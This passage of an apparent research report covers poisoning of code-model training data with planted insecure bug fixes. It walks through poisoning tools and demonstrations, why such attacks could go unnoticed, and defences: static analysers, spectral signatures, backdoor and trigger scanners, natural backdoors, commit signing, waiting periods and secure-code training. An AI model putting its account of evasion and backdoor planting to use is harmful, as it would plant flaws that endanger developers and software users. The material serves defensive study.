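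The test assumed that the code was already in public repositories, the main source of data for code corpora. Poison Fountain delivers poisoned code through web pages, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues mention another tool that packages it into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. They did not measure that tool's reach. New repositories of this kind would also have to meet the popularity thresholds that some developers set.

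Output from a different kind of tool, Nepenthes, has reached a finished training set. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that wastes a crawler's time by leading it through an endless series of computer-generated pages. The researchers searched two of the monthly crawls behind FineWeb, a widely used public collection of web text, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search could not have found Poison Fountain's output.

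One page of nonsense will not noticeably change a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the material they collected, so they could not measure its effect. In Poison Fountain's Reddit forum, 39.5% of the threads included a claim that the service works, but these claims are not evidence that it has affected any model.

### Why a successful attack might go unreported

None of the studies or incident reports described so far identifies a production code model that wrote insecure code because someone planted bug fixes in its training data. The attackers behind PolinRider and XZ Utils put malicious changes into real projects, but investigators describe both as attempts to break into computers, not to influence models.

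The news report *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes how a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, for under $100 in about an hour. The demonstration shows the danger of trusting a model from an unknown source, but it doesn't show that an outsider has changed a model through the public code its developer collected.

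The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that successful attacks are rare or absent, but its strength depends on how likely people would be to discover and report one. If *r* is the chance that a successful attack would have become public by now, then hearing of none changes the odds that one has happened as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − *r*)

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a successful attack when *r*, the chance that such an attack would have been discovered and reported, is higher. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an attack has succeeded, a figure chosen arbitrarily for this example. If *r* is 90%, the lack of reports should reduce that estimate to about 2%. If *r* is 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

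For planted fixes, *r* is probably low, because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data and a planted flaw looks like an honest mistake. Even a model that responds oddly to a particular cue would not prove an attack, since models can learn such "natural backdoors" from ordinary data. A company that found a planted fix might also remove it quietly, because publishing the details would embarrass the company and could help other attackers.

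The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones, since routine tests or users' complaints would probably have revealed a large drop in a leading model's programming skill. A narrow flaw could go unnoticed for much longer. Akhoundali and colleagues found path traversal vulnerabilities in chatbot answers because they already knew the pattern from public projects and asked for the kind of program in which it appears.

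## Finding planted fixes in data and in trained models

Developers who screen training data or test a finished model for planted fixes usually don't know which flaw to look for. They may want to know whether a piece of code is insecure, whether somebody planted it, or whether it changed a model, and each question needs different evidence. They can show that the code is insecure by reading or attacking it. To show that somebody planted it deliberately, they need evidence from the circumstances, such as who submitted the change and what else that person submitted. To show that it changed a model, they need a clean model for comparison.

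### Checking the code for known flaws

Any screening method will miss some bad examples and flag some good ones. Three rates describe how well it works:

- detection rate: the share of bad examples that it flags
- false-alarm rate: the share of good examples that it flags
- precision: the share of its flags that are right

Static analysers are fast enough to run on a large collection of code. Improta ran one, Semgrep, on 1,200 short Python examples after replacing the safe code in 60 of them with insecure code. Semgrep flagged 35 of the 60 insecure examples (58%) and 80 of the 1,140 safe ones (7%), so only 30% of its flags were correct. With 240 poisoned examples, its precision rose to 80%, mostly because more of the examples were poisoned, but it still detected only 62% of them.

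False alarms can be far more common in real projects. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on sorting such warnings with language models, describes an earlier test in which two experts checked 50 randomly chosen warnings from real software and confirmed 43 as false alarms. A language model removed over 85% of the false alarms in the sample, but the sample contained no confirmed flaws, so the test couldn't show whether the model would also have removed warnings about real flaws.

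Once developers have found one planted fix, they can use near-duplicate search to look for copies in forks and unrelated projects. The search has to compare patches rather than whole files, because a file is almost identical before and after a two-line fix. But a two-line patch contains so little text that an honest fix may match it by chance. Honest programmers also copy one another, as the spread of the insecure file server showed, so a group of similar changes justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack. None of the poisoning studies described here gives detection or false-alarm rates for near-duplicate search.

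### Looking for examples that stand out

Outlier methods don't require a description of the flaw. They rely on poisoned examples sharing some feature that makes a model process them differently. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data, then records the numbers the model computes internally for each example *i* as a vector *r*<sub>i</sub>.

The method called spectral signatures finds the direction *v* in which the vectors vary most. It then gives each example the score

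*s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*r*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*)²

where *m* is the average of all the vectors, and flags the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead sorts the vectors into groups, usually two, and treats the smaller group as poisoned.

Both methods did worse than static analysis in Improta's tests, where the poisoned examples had no trigger. The table compares Semgrep with spectral signatures run on three small code models.

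| Method | Detection rate, 5% poison | Precision, 5% poison | Detection rate, 20% poison | Precision, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 58% | 30% | 62% | 80% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 28% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 8% | 7% | 12% | 25% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3% |

On unpoisoned data, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the variant of the method.

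Spectral signatures worked better for Rubel and colleagues. On their small models, discarding 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poison for all but one of their attacks. For that attack, removing 80% of the poison required discarding 60% of the data. The developer also has to guess the poison rate to decide how much to discard. The version of activation clustering that Schuster and colleagues tested required even more advance knowledge, in the form of a set of known poisoned examples.

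*CoProtector* (2021) proposed poisoning open-source code to deter companies from training on it without permission, and tested whether those companies could remove the poison. When less than 1% of the data was poisoned, more than 89.4% of the examples that each of the two outlier detection methods discarded were clean. On the original data, before any poison was added, activation clustering discarded 194,065 examples, or 49.2% of the total.

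### 250 planted fixes among 74 million

Even a detector far more accurate than any method described above would produce mostly false alarms if planted fixes were rare enough. Suppose a developer has 74 million commits, as many as *Seed-Coder* gathered, and 250 of them are planted. A detector that flags 99% of the planted commits and 1% of the others would flag about 248 planted commits and about 740,000 others.

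The detector flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 planted commits

0.01 × 73,999,750 ≈ 740,000 other commits

so only about 0.03% of the flagged commits are planted, or one in 3,000. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged commit, checking them all would take about 70 working years.

In general, if a share π of the commits is planted, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

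Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would add two or three planted commits to those flagged and barely change the precision. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0003%, or three commits in a million.

With Semgrep's rates from Improta's first test, the detector would flag about 145 of the planted commits along with 5.2 million others. A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two such detectors with the 99% and 1% rates would both flag about 245 planted commits and 7,400 others, which a team could review. In practice, detectors often misclassify the same code, so the real gain would be smaller.

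### Removing insecure code without proving intent

The calculation is discouraging for someone who wants to catch an attacker, but much less so for someone who only wants cleaner data. A developer could discard all 740,000 flagged commits, which would remove 99% of the planted ones and only 1% of the collection. Ordinary quality filters already remove much more than that.

An insecure fix is worth removing even if its author made an honest mistake, because a model can learn the same thing from it. Such mistakes are common. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

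With the same error rates, a much larger share of a detector's flags would be right if the developer looked for insecure commits instead of planted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 74 million commits are insecure for any reason. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones would flag about 733,000 commits correctly and about as many wrongly. Half of its flags would be right, compared with one in 3,000 for planted commits.

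Discarding all the flagged commits, however, may remove many of the good examples that would have counteracted a planted flaw. Static analysers look for code that handles passwords, database queries and other sensitive matters, so the sound code they flag by mistake is probably of the same kind. Repairing the insecure commits or checking the flags more carefully would preserve some of these examples.

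Intent still matters because a developer who learns that somebody planted a fix can check that person's other contributions and warn the projects that accepted them.

### AI vulnerability finders as screeners

Language models have become much better at recognising insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, which first appeared in March 2026, includes a test on 300 pieces of insecure code covering 15 kinds of flaw. The researchers had disguised half to evade static analysers and half to evade GPT-4. The table gives the share of flaws that each model recognised, with and without being told which flaw to look for.

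| Model | Disguised from static analysers, no hint | Disguised from GPT-4, no hint | Disguised from static analysers, flaw named | Disguised from GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 12% | 67% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

All 300 pieces of code were insecure, so the test did not measure false alarms, and a program that called everything insecure would have scored 100%.

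Another paper, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), reports discouraging false-alarm rates. General-purpose models asked to judge single functions wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 called 64.7% of all the functions insecure. A specialised security model did best, wrongly flagging 9.7% of the sound functions and, judging by its other scores, finding about 84% of the flaws. The paper argues for specialised models, so its comparison may favour them, and newer general models may well do better. But a 15% false-alarm rate would mean about 11 million false alarms among 74 million commits.

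A model that reads one function at a time also can't see the rest of the program, so it can't tell whether a missing permission check is a flaw or whether another file performs the check. An agent can open the other files, run the program and try to break in. Lbath and colleagues count a vulnerability as confirmed only when the system produces a proof, such as an input that triggers it. By this standard, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help by October 2025. Models with downloadable weights later became about as good at finding and confirming flaws, but not at patching them.

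These agents also find flaws that people have missed for years. In 2026 the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled, and reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code became several times more common. An adversary who plants a fix in a popular project must now expect many strangers to examine it with such tools, perhaps before any model developer collects it.

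A working attack is much stronger evidence than a warning, so agents could remove most of the false alarms that make static analysis impractical. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since a first check of all 74 million commits would cost $7.4 million at an assumed ten cents each, which a leading developer could afford. Confirming each suspected flaw would cost more, and many old commits belong to programs that no longer run. Akhoundali and colleagues could automatically run only about half of the samples they suspected.

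Nobody knows how many flaws the agents miss in real software, which is partly why Lbath and colleagues rate systems by the share of their reported results that prove correct. That share varies widely: the best systems reach expert level, but maintainers also receive many invalid reports. Agents may have trouble with flaws that depend on an unwritten rule, such as who may see which receipt.

AI vulnerability finders therefore make it more practical to remove insecure fixes from training data, but they do little to show whether anyone planted them.

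### Scanning a finished model for chosen flaws

Someone who downloads a model or uses it over the internet can't screen its training data and has to test the model itself. CodeScan, the scanner that the March 2026 paper introduced, does this without access to the model's parameters. The user names a kind of flaw and supplies 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan then works through these steps:

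1. It adds the same token to the end of all 20 pieces and asks the model to continue each one.
2. It replaces variable names and values with placeholders and checks whether many of the continuations share the same structure.
3. If they do, it asks a second language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the shared code contains the chosen flaw. If so, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the process with the next token in a long list.

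The idea behind this search is that a model trained to write a particular piece of insecure code will usually finish it once given the first token, even without the trigger. Comparing the code's structure matters because a poisoned model may write the same flaw with different variable names each time.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. The main test used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and covered three kinds of flaw. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though its precision scores imply that it identified the wrong code in three of them. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models as poisoned, or 7.4%. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. An older scanner designed for ordinary text wrongly flagged 19 of the 27.

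GPT-5 mini seems to account for most of this accuracy. When the researchers left out the structural comparison and had GPT-5 mini examine all the output, the results were nearly as good, with three false alarms on clean models. But the scan took about three times as long as CodeScan's average of just under an hour.

CodeScan's few errors came mostly from GPT-5 mini, which sometimes flagged incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable. CodeScan also missed one of three insecure patterns that the researchers had planted in the same model, although the model rarely produced that pattern. In another test, it recovered the planted flaw from models that seldom wrote it, so a scan could reveal some poisoning before users saw the flaw often enough to notice.

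These results don't establish that CodeScan would find the effects of planted bug fixes. The researchers put the poison directly into fine-tuning data, at rates of 1% to 5% in the main test, and taught each model specific pieces of insecure code. A planted fix might instead teach a model to leave out a check, and the missing code has no first token to complete. CodeScan also finds only the kinds of flaw its user thinks to name, and it reports a model as poisoned whenever the model consistently writes the named flaw, even if the model learned it from honest programmers' code.

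### Searching for unknown triggers

If a model writes insecure code only when a trigger is present, a tester may also want to find the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that testers can use without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. The researchers found that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner collects this text from the model, picks out recurring phrases, and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. In particular, it looks for phrases that make the output unusually predictable or that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

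The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, though a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would get the same result about a quarter of the time.

The trigger in the other six models made them write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these models by finding phrases that at least doubled the share of insecure programs, as measured by the static analyser CodeQL. One phrase did not resemble the real trigger but had a similar effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that triggers for insecure code are harder to reconstruct than those for a fixed response, because the output varies. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders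 can't use it on closed models.

Memorisation may not be a reliable clue. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. In their own method, they train a second model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

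The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference, so a person can examine the top of the list. On eight backdoored models, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. None of these backdoors made a model write insecure code. The method also depends on the ordinary prompts not triggering the hidden behaviour. If common bug reports brought out a planted flaw, the second model could learn to imitate the flaw too, and the difference would shrink.

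*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to find triggers in a model's parameters, and *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and assumed that the tester already knew what bad behaviour the trigger caused. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

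A planted fix may need no trigger beyond an ordinary request to repair a certain kind of bug, so a tester would do better to try many such requests than to search for a secret phrase.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even a working trigger may be a natural backdoor, meaning one that nobody planted. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for natural backdoors in code models that nobody had poisoned. For each of 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, they tried to find variable or function names that would push the model towards the target, which was always a wrong answer.

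The effect was largest when models had to judge whether code was defective. A new name changed UniXcoder's verdict in the chosen direction in 62% or 74% of cases, depending on the direction. In code repair, the aim was to make models replace a symbol with its opposite, such as "true" with "false", and the three models tested did so in only 1% to 9% of cases. Two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, gave summaries with the opposite meaning in about 3% to 10% of cases.

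Chen and colleagues traced these effects partly to uneven training data. If a word such as "filename" appears unusually often with one kind of answer, a model may learn to treat the word as a sign of that answer. To test this, they deleted words from the triggers they had found. Deleting the word most strongly linked to the answer usually weakened the trigger much more than deleting another word. Changing the training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, made little difference.

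Deliberately planted backdoors succeeded more often, close to 100% of the time in the same defect-detection task, so a very reliable trigger is better evidence of poisoning than a weak one. But the success rates of natural and planted triggers can overlap, since UniXcoder's 74% is higher than the rate for many deliberate attacks on code models. Planted triggers also clearly shifted a model's internal activity, while activity from natural triggers was mixed in with activity from ordinary examples. Improta's poisoned examples, which had no trigger, were similarly hard to tell apart from ordinary ones.

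Most existing defences didn't work consistently against natural backdoors. Activation clustering reduced the trigger's success rate in UniXcoder's defect detection from 68% to 29%, averaged over both directions, but raised it in CodeT5 from 6% to 12%. The most effective defence was to find a trigger and then train the model to ignore it, which cut UniXcoder's rate to about 1%. Developers can do this without knowing whether anyone planted the trigger, just as they can remove an insecure fix without knowing its author's intent.

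A developer testing whether planted fixes changed a model might not have to retrain it from the beginning, because many published recipes use commits only late in training. If a copy of the model was saved before that stage, the developer could repeat the rest of the training from that copy twice, with and without the suspect commits, and compare how often the two versions write the flaw.

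## Keeping planted fixes out and limiting the harm

Some defences work without anyone recognising a planted fix. Model developers can choose code whose origin they can check, wait for other people to find its flaws, train models to write secure code, and test what the models write. These measures also reduce the damage from honest mistakes, so they may be worthwhile even if nobody plants a fix.

### Checking where a fix came from

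A developer who wants to train a model only on commits by trusted programmers can't rely on the author's name, because Git records whatever name the committer enters. In 2021, someone added malicious commits to the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of real contributors (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*).

A signed commit is better evidence. The programmer's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the commit later, the signature no longer matches. Signatures could therefore expose rewritten history like PolinRider's, unless the attackers also stole the secret keys from the computers they infected.

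Most programmers don't sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla examined five years of commits in 60 leading repositories, leaving out those made by bots or through GitHub's website. Only about 10% of the rest had a signature that GitHub could verify. The share was 28.4% in security projects and 2.6% in machine-learning projects. They suspect that many programmers don't know about signing or find the keys hard to manage.

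*Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) reports that 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits were signed. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make or merge on its website, so most people with signed commits had never used a key of their own. Only 0.74% of 62.6 million authors had a personal signing key. GitHub's signature shows that a change went through someone's account, which is little help if the account was stolen.

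A developer who accepted only personally signed commits would exclude more than 99% of authors and could still collect a planted fix, because a signature ties a change to a key but doesn't show that the code is sound or its author is honest. Jia Tan, the contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor, could have signed every commit.

Developers could also look at how long a contributor has worked on a project, who merged the change and whether anyone reviewed it. This history is harder to fake than a star count, though Jia Tan built one over more than two years. A maintainer's approval may also be weaker evidence than it used to be that a person checked the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of pull requests from AI agents had no recorded human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology company where agents worked through employees' accounts,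 so a name in the approval record did not necessarily mean that a person had read the change.

Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest favouring code that people have modified since it was written, because unmodified code was probably little used. They had no direct evidence that unmodified code is worse. In their sample of the most heavily cleaned version of The Stack v2, about 53% of the files had never changed after their creation. Excluding all unmodified files would therefore remove more than half of the corpus, including many new and little-known projects. It would not remove a planted fix from a busy project, because the fix would count as another modification.

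### Fixed copies and waiting periods

Once developers have chosen their data, they can keep a fixed copy with a hash for each file. This guards against later swaps and lets them look up which of their models trained on a planted fix, even if someone discovers it years later.

Waiting before making the copy final gives other people time to find and remove bad material. Carlini and colleagues calculated what this would achieve for Wikipedia, where editors took an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over a period *T*, and editors needed a time Δ to undo a bad edit, the share of articles protected from a single edit at a random moment would be

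1 − Δ/*T* = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

for a copying period of one day. If Wikipedia instead held each copy for corrections, lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Software projects have begun to use similar delays against malicious packages. In July 2025 GitHub added a "cooldown" to Dependabot, its tool for updating the packages a project uses, to let projects wait before accepting a new version. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had tried the feature by the end of April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could establish one, and the usual delay was seven days. They did not measure how many attacks the delays prevented.

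Waiting a week would have been long enough to avoid the malware in Neutralinojs, which investigators found after three days, but not the XZ Utils backdoor, which took five weeks to discover. Jia Tan's unsafe change to libarchive lasted about 28 months. Ordinary vulnerabilities often last longer. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, though GitHub warned that its method probably overstated the figure. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package registry.

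A rough calculation shows what this means for training data. Suppose people find flaws at a steady rate and have found half of them after 218 weeks. The share they find within *t* weeks is then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/218</sup>

| Waiting period | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.3% |
| 6 months | 8% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 4 years | 48% |

These figures may be too pessimistic now that AI tools are finding old vulnerabilities much faster. But a developer who waited a year would probably still miss most subtle flaws, and the model's training data would lack the past year's libraries and security fixes. Waiting would help least with little-known projects, because few people are looking for their flaws.

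Dropping only reverted changes would remove very little. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers had reverted 1.6% of human commits and 1.1% of commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Later commits repair many flawed changes that were never reverted, so a developer using a waiting period should look for those repairs as well.

### Removing flawed code and adding corrections

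Developers can also remove code that a security tool flags. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. The static analyser Semgrep flagged 4.98% of them. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the full set and another on a set without the functions that were flagged or broken. They then had each copy write the same 551,641 functions.

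Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first model and 2.16% from the second. The two models did about equally well on functional correctness, so losing about 257,000 training examples had no obvious downside.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning data affect how often a model repeats recognisable bad patterns, but weaker evidence about security. Semgrep's rules also covered matters such as maintainability, and the researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the model's output. A flaw that Semgrep can't detect would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output.

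Other tests of the same idea are smaller or less direct. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) removed the 6% of functions that another analyser, Bandit, had flagged, but they tested their two models on only five requests. Most of the answers didn't work, so the comparison is weak evidence about security. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on code vetted by a judging model made models more secure without making them less useful, while fine-tuning on unvetted code could make them less secure.

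A developer can pair a vulnerable version with its real correction and train the model to tell them apart, instead of deleting the vulnerable one. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, had a language model build such pairs from real vulnerabilities. Their training method rewards individual tokens as well as the whole program, which suits security fixes because a safe program may differ from an unsafe one by a single condition. They report substantially fewer vulnerabilities on several benchmarks.

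But if the correction is a planted fix, the model learns to prefer the insecure version. Developers who use public corrections this way need to test them, ideally by attacking the program before and after the change.

### Training models to write secure code

Developers can also train a model directly in secure habits, which might weaken the effect of a planted flaw even if nobody knows it is there. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) began *SecureVibe* by comparing how two agents worked on tasks that both had completed. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for unstated security requirements.

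The researchers then trained the weaker agent, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, on 1,648 examples. Some showed ordinary or secure coding, while others taught it to identify unstated security requirements or write security tests. One version of the method then added reinforcement learning. An attempt scored 1 if it passed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and -0.5 if it failed both. The penalties were larger for producing no usable patch.

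The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench, which tests complete web applications by attacking them. It rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark of 186 feature requests, for types of flaw absent from the training data. The agent also became slightly better at ordinary bug repair. The gains on unfamiliar flaws are encouraging because a developer wouldn't know which flaw an adversary had planted.

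This kind of reinforcement learning could miss planted flaws because it scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task, so it needs at least one attempt that does better than the rest. If a model always left out the same permission check, all its working attempts would score 0.5 and there would be no secure attempt to reinforce. Wang and colleagues' other version addresses this by giving a copy of the model a description of the vulnerability and training the original to imitate that copy. But someone has to supply the description, and this version made the agent worse at completing the tasks it trained on.

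Earlier methods often made code more secure but less likely to work. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* measures security and function together. Its method raised this combined score by about 10% over the untrained models, while earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%. The method's reward also penalises programs much shorter than the model's original answer, since an empty program would otherwise count as perfectly secure.

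*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about reported gains. Kadam retested 66 techniques for improving AI-written code, including special instructions, repeated checking and fine-tuning, and compared them with generating several answers and choosing the best. Only one clearly beat this simple method on the technique's main aim, and chance alone would produce about one. The security techniques reduced warnings from analysers much more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

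Wang and colleagues tested security by running the code, so their results don't depend on whether an analyser flags it. But they did not start their training from a poisoned model. Hu and colleagues found that a planted command could survive later training on clean data, and it is not yet known whether training for security would remove a planted coding flaw more reliably.

### Checking the code a model writes

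A check on the finished code works the same way whether the flaw came from a planted fix, a programmer's honest mistake or a downloaded model that was poisoned. If a program shows one member another's receipts, a test can reveal this without any information about the model's training. Because the check happens after the other defences, it can also catch flaws they all missed.

Static analysis is the easiest check to run, but it misses many vulnerabilities. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), 654 of 1,355 Python files passed both analysers. An AI agent then looked for weaknesses in those 654 files, tried to exploit them, and demonstrated a vulnerability in more than one in eight files.

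A static analyser can estimate the share of secure code accurately and still misclassify many individual samples. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 AI-written samples and judged 61% secure. Semgrep classified almost the same share, 60%, as secure, but its classifications matched theirs on only 65% of the samples.

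Analysers can still help when they detect the problem. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote. If it raised a warning, their system deleted the suspect code and showed the model the warning before it continued. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model produced 1.7 times as much output as normal. A method that used repeated repairs reached 66.2%, but with 9.8 times the normal output.

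The same feedback can break a program. One benchmark's specification required the server to accept outside connections, which Semgrep flags as risky. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues also found that analyser-based methods significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons on another benchmark. Independent checks confirmed a significant security gain in only two of those comparisons.

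Security tests that attack the running program don't depend on an analyser's warnings, but someone has to think of the right attack. In Wang and colleagues' study, even among the better agent's working solutions, writing a relevant security test correlated only weakly with a secure result (0.20), compared with 0.47 for writing the relevant protection.

Review by people or AI agents can find flaws that no test checks for. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 real changes to large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. The projects had accepted them all, so whatever review they received was not enough.

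Eight leading models received each change, its commit message and the surrounding code, without any hint about the flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the actual cause. Success rates ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, and 23 of the flaws were not found by any model. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem.

This is the closest published test of whether an AI reviewer could stop a planted fix before a project merges it. The best results suggest that such reviewers would catch many insecure changes that people have let through. But the flaws were accidental, so the test doesn't show how well the models would handle a change meant to deceive them. A reviewing model may also have learned from the same planted fixes as the model that wrote the code, so it could accept the flaw. Using a different model would reduce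 this risk, though both may have trained on much of the same public code.

Human reviewers seem more wary of AI-written security changes. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 79.2% of those by people in the same repositories. The lower merge rate doesn't show that maintainers rejected the insecure ones, and Rabbi and colleagues found little sign that they did.

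### Limiting what an agent can run

An agent that runs commands can do harm before anyone reviews its work. Developers can confine it to a sandbox, an environment with access only to certain files and internet addresses, and require a person's approval for anything else. OpenAI launched its Codex coding agent in 2025 with internet access switched off while it worked. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code and reported that the sandbox had cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

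A sandbox without internet access would have blocked the command that Hu and colleagues planted, because it had to download a program. But an agent in such a sandbox may be unable to fetch packages or documentation that it needs. A sandbox also offers almost no protection against a planted fix of the kind described here. An agent can leave out a permission check without doing anything the sandbox forbids, and the harm comes later, when the finished program runs somewhere else.

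### What governments ask for

US government guidance on data poisoning is voluntary. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences in which data poisoning is one of the main categories. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge. The document also gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary and discusses the limits of known defences.

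In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check hashes, and use digital signatures to confirm later changes. These steps mainly protect data from tampering after collection, and would not reveal that a properly recorded bug fix was insecure from the start.

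The European Union's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. This rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. High-risk uses include recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding assistant would not normally fall under Article 15.

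Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, the deadline is August 2027. Companies must document where their training data came from and how they cleaned it, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Companies must also publish a summary of their training content, but a summary that names GitHub as a source would not help anyone find a planted fix. The most powerful models must also have adequate cybersecurity. None of these rules specifically requires a company to check its training code for vulnerabilities.

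### What the laboratories say they do

The leading laboratories have said more about checking code than about protecting the data their models learn from. Yang and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer agents that review changes for vulnerabilities before a project merges them. Dedicated security tools had mixed results. With OpenAI's security plug-in, a model found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than it did in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. On the tasks it completed, Anthropic's security system found 7.7 points more than the same model without it, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

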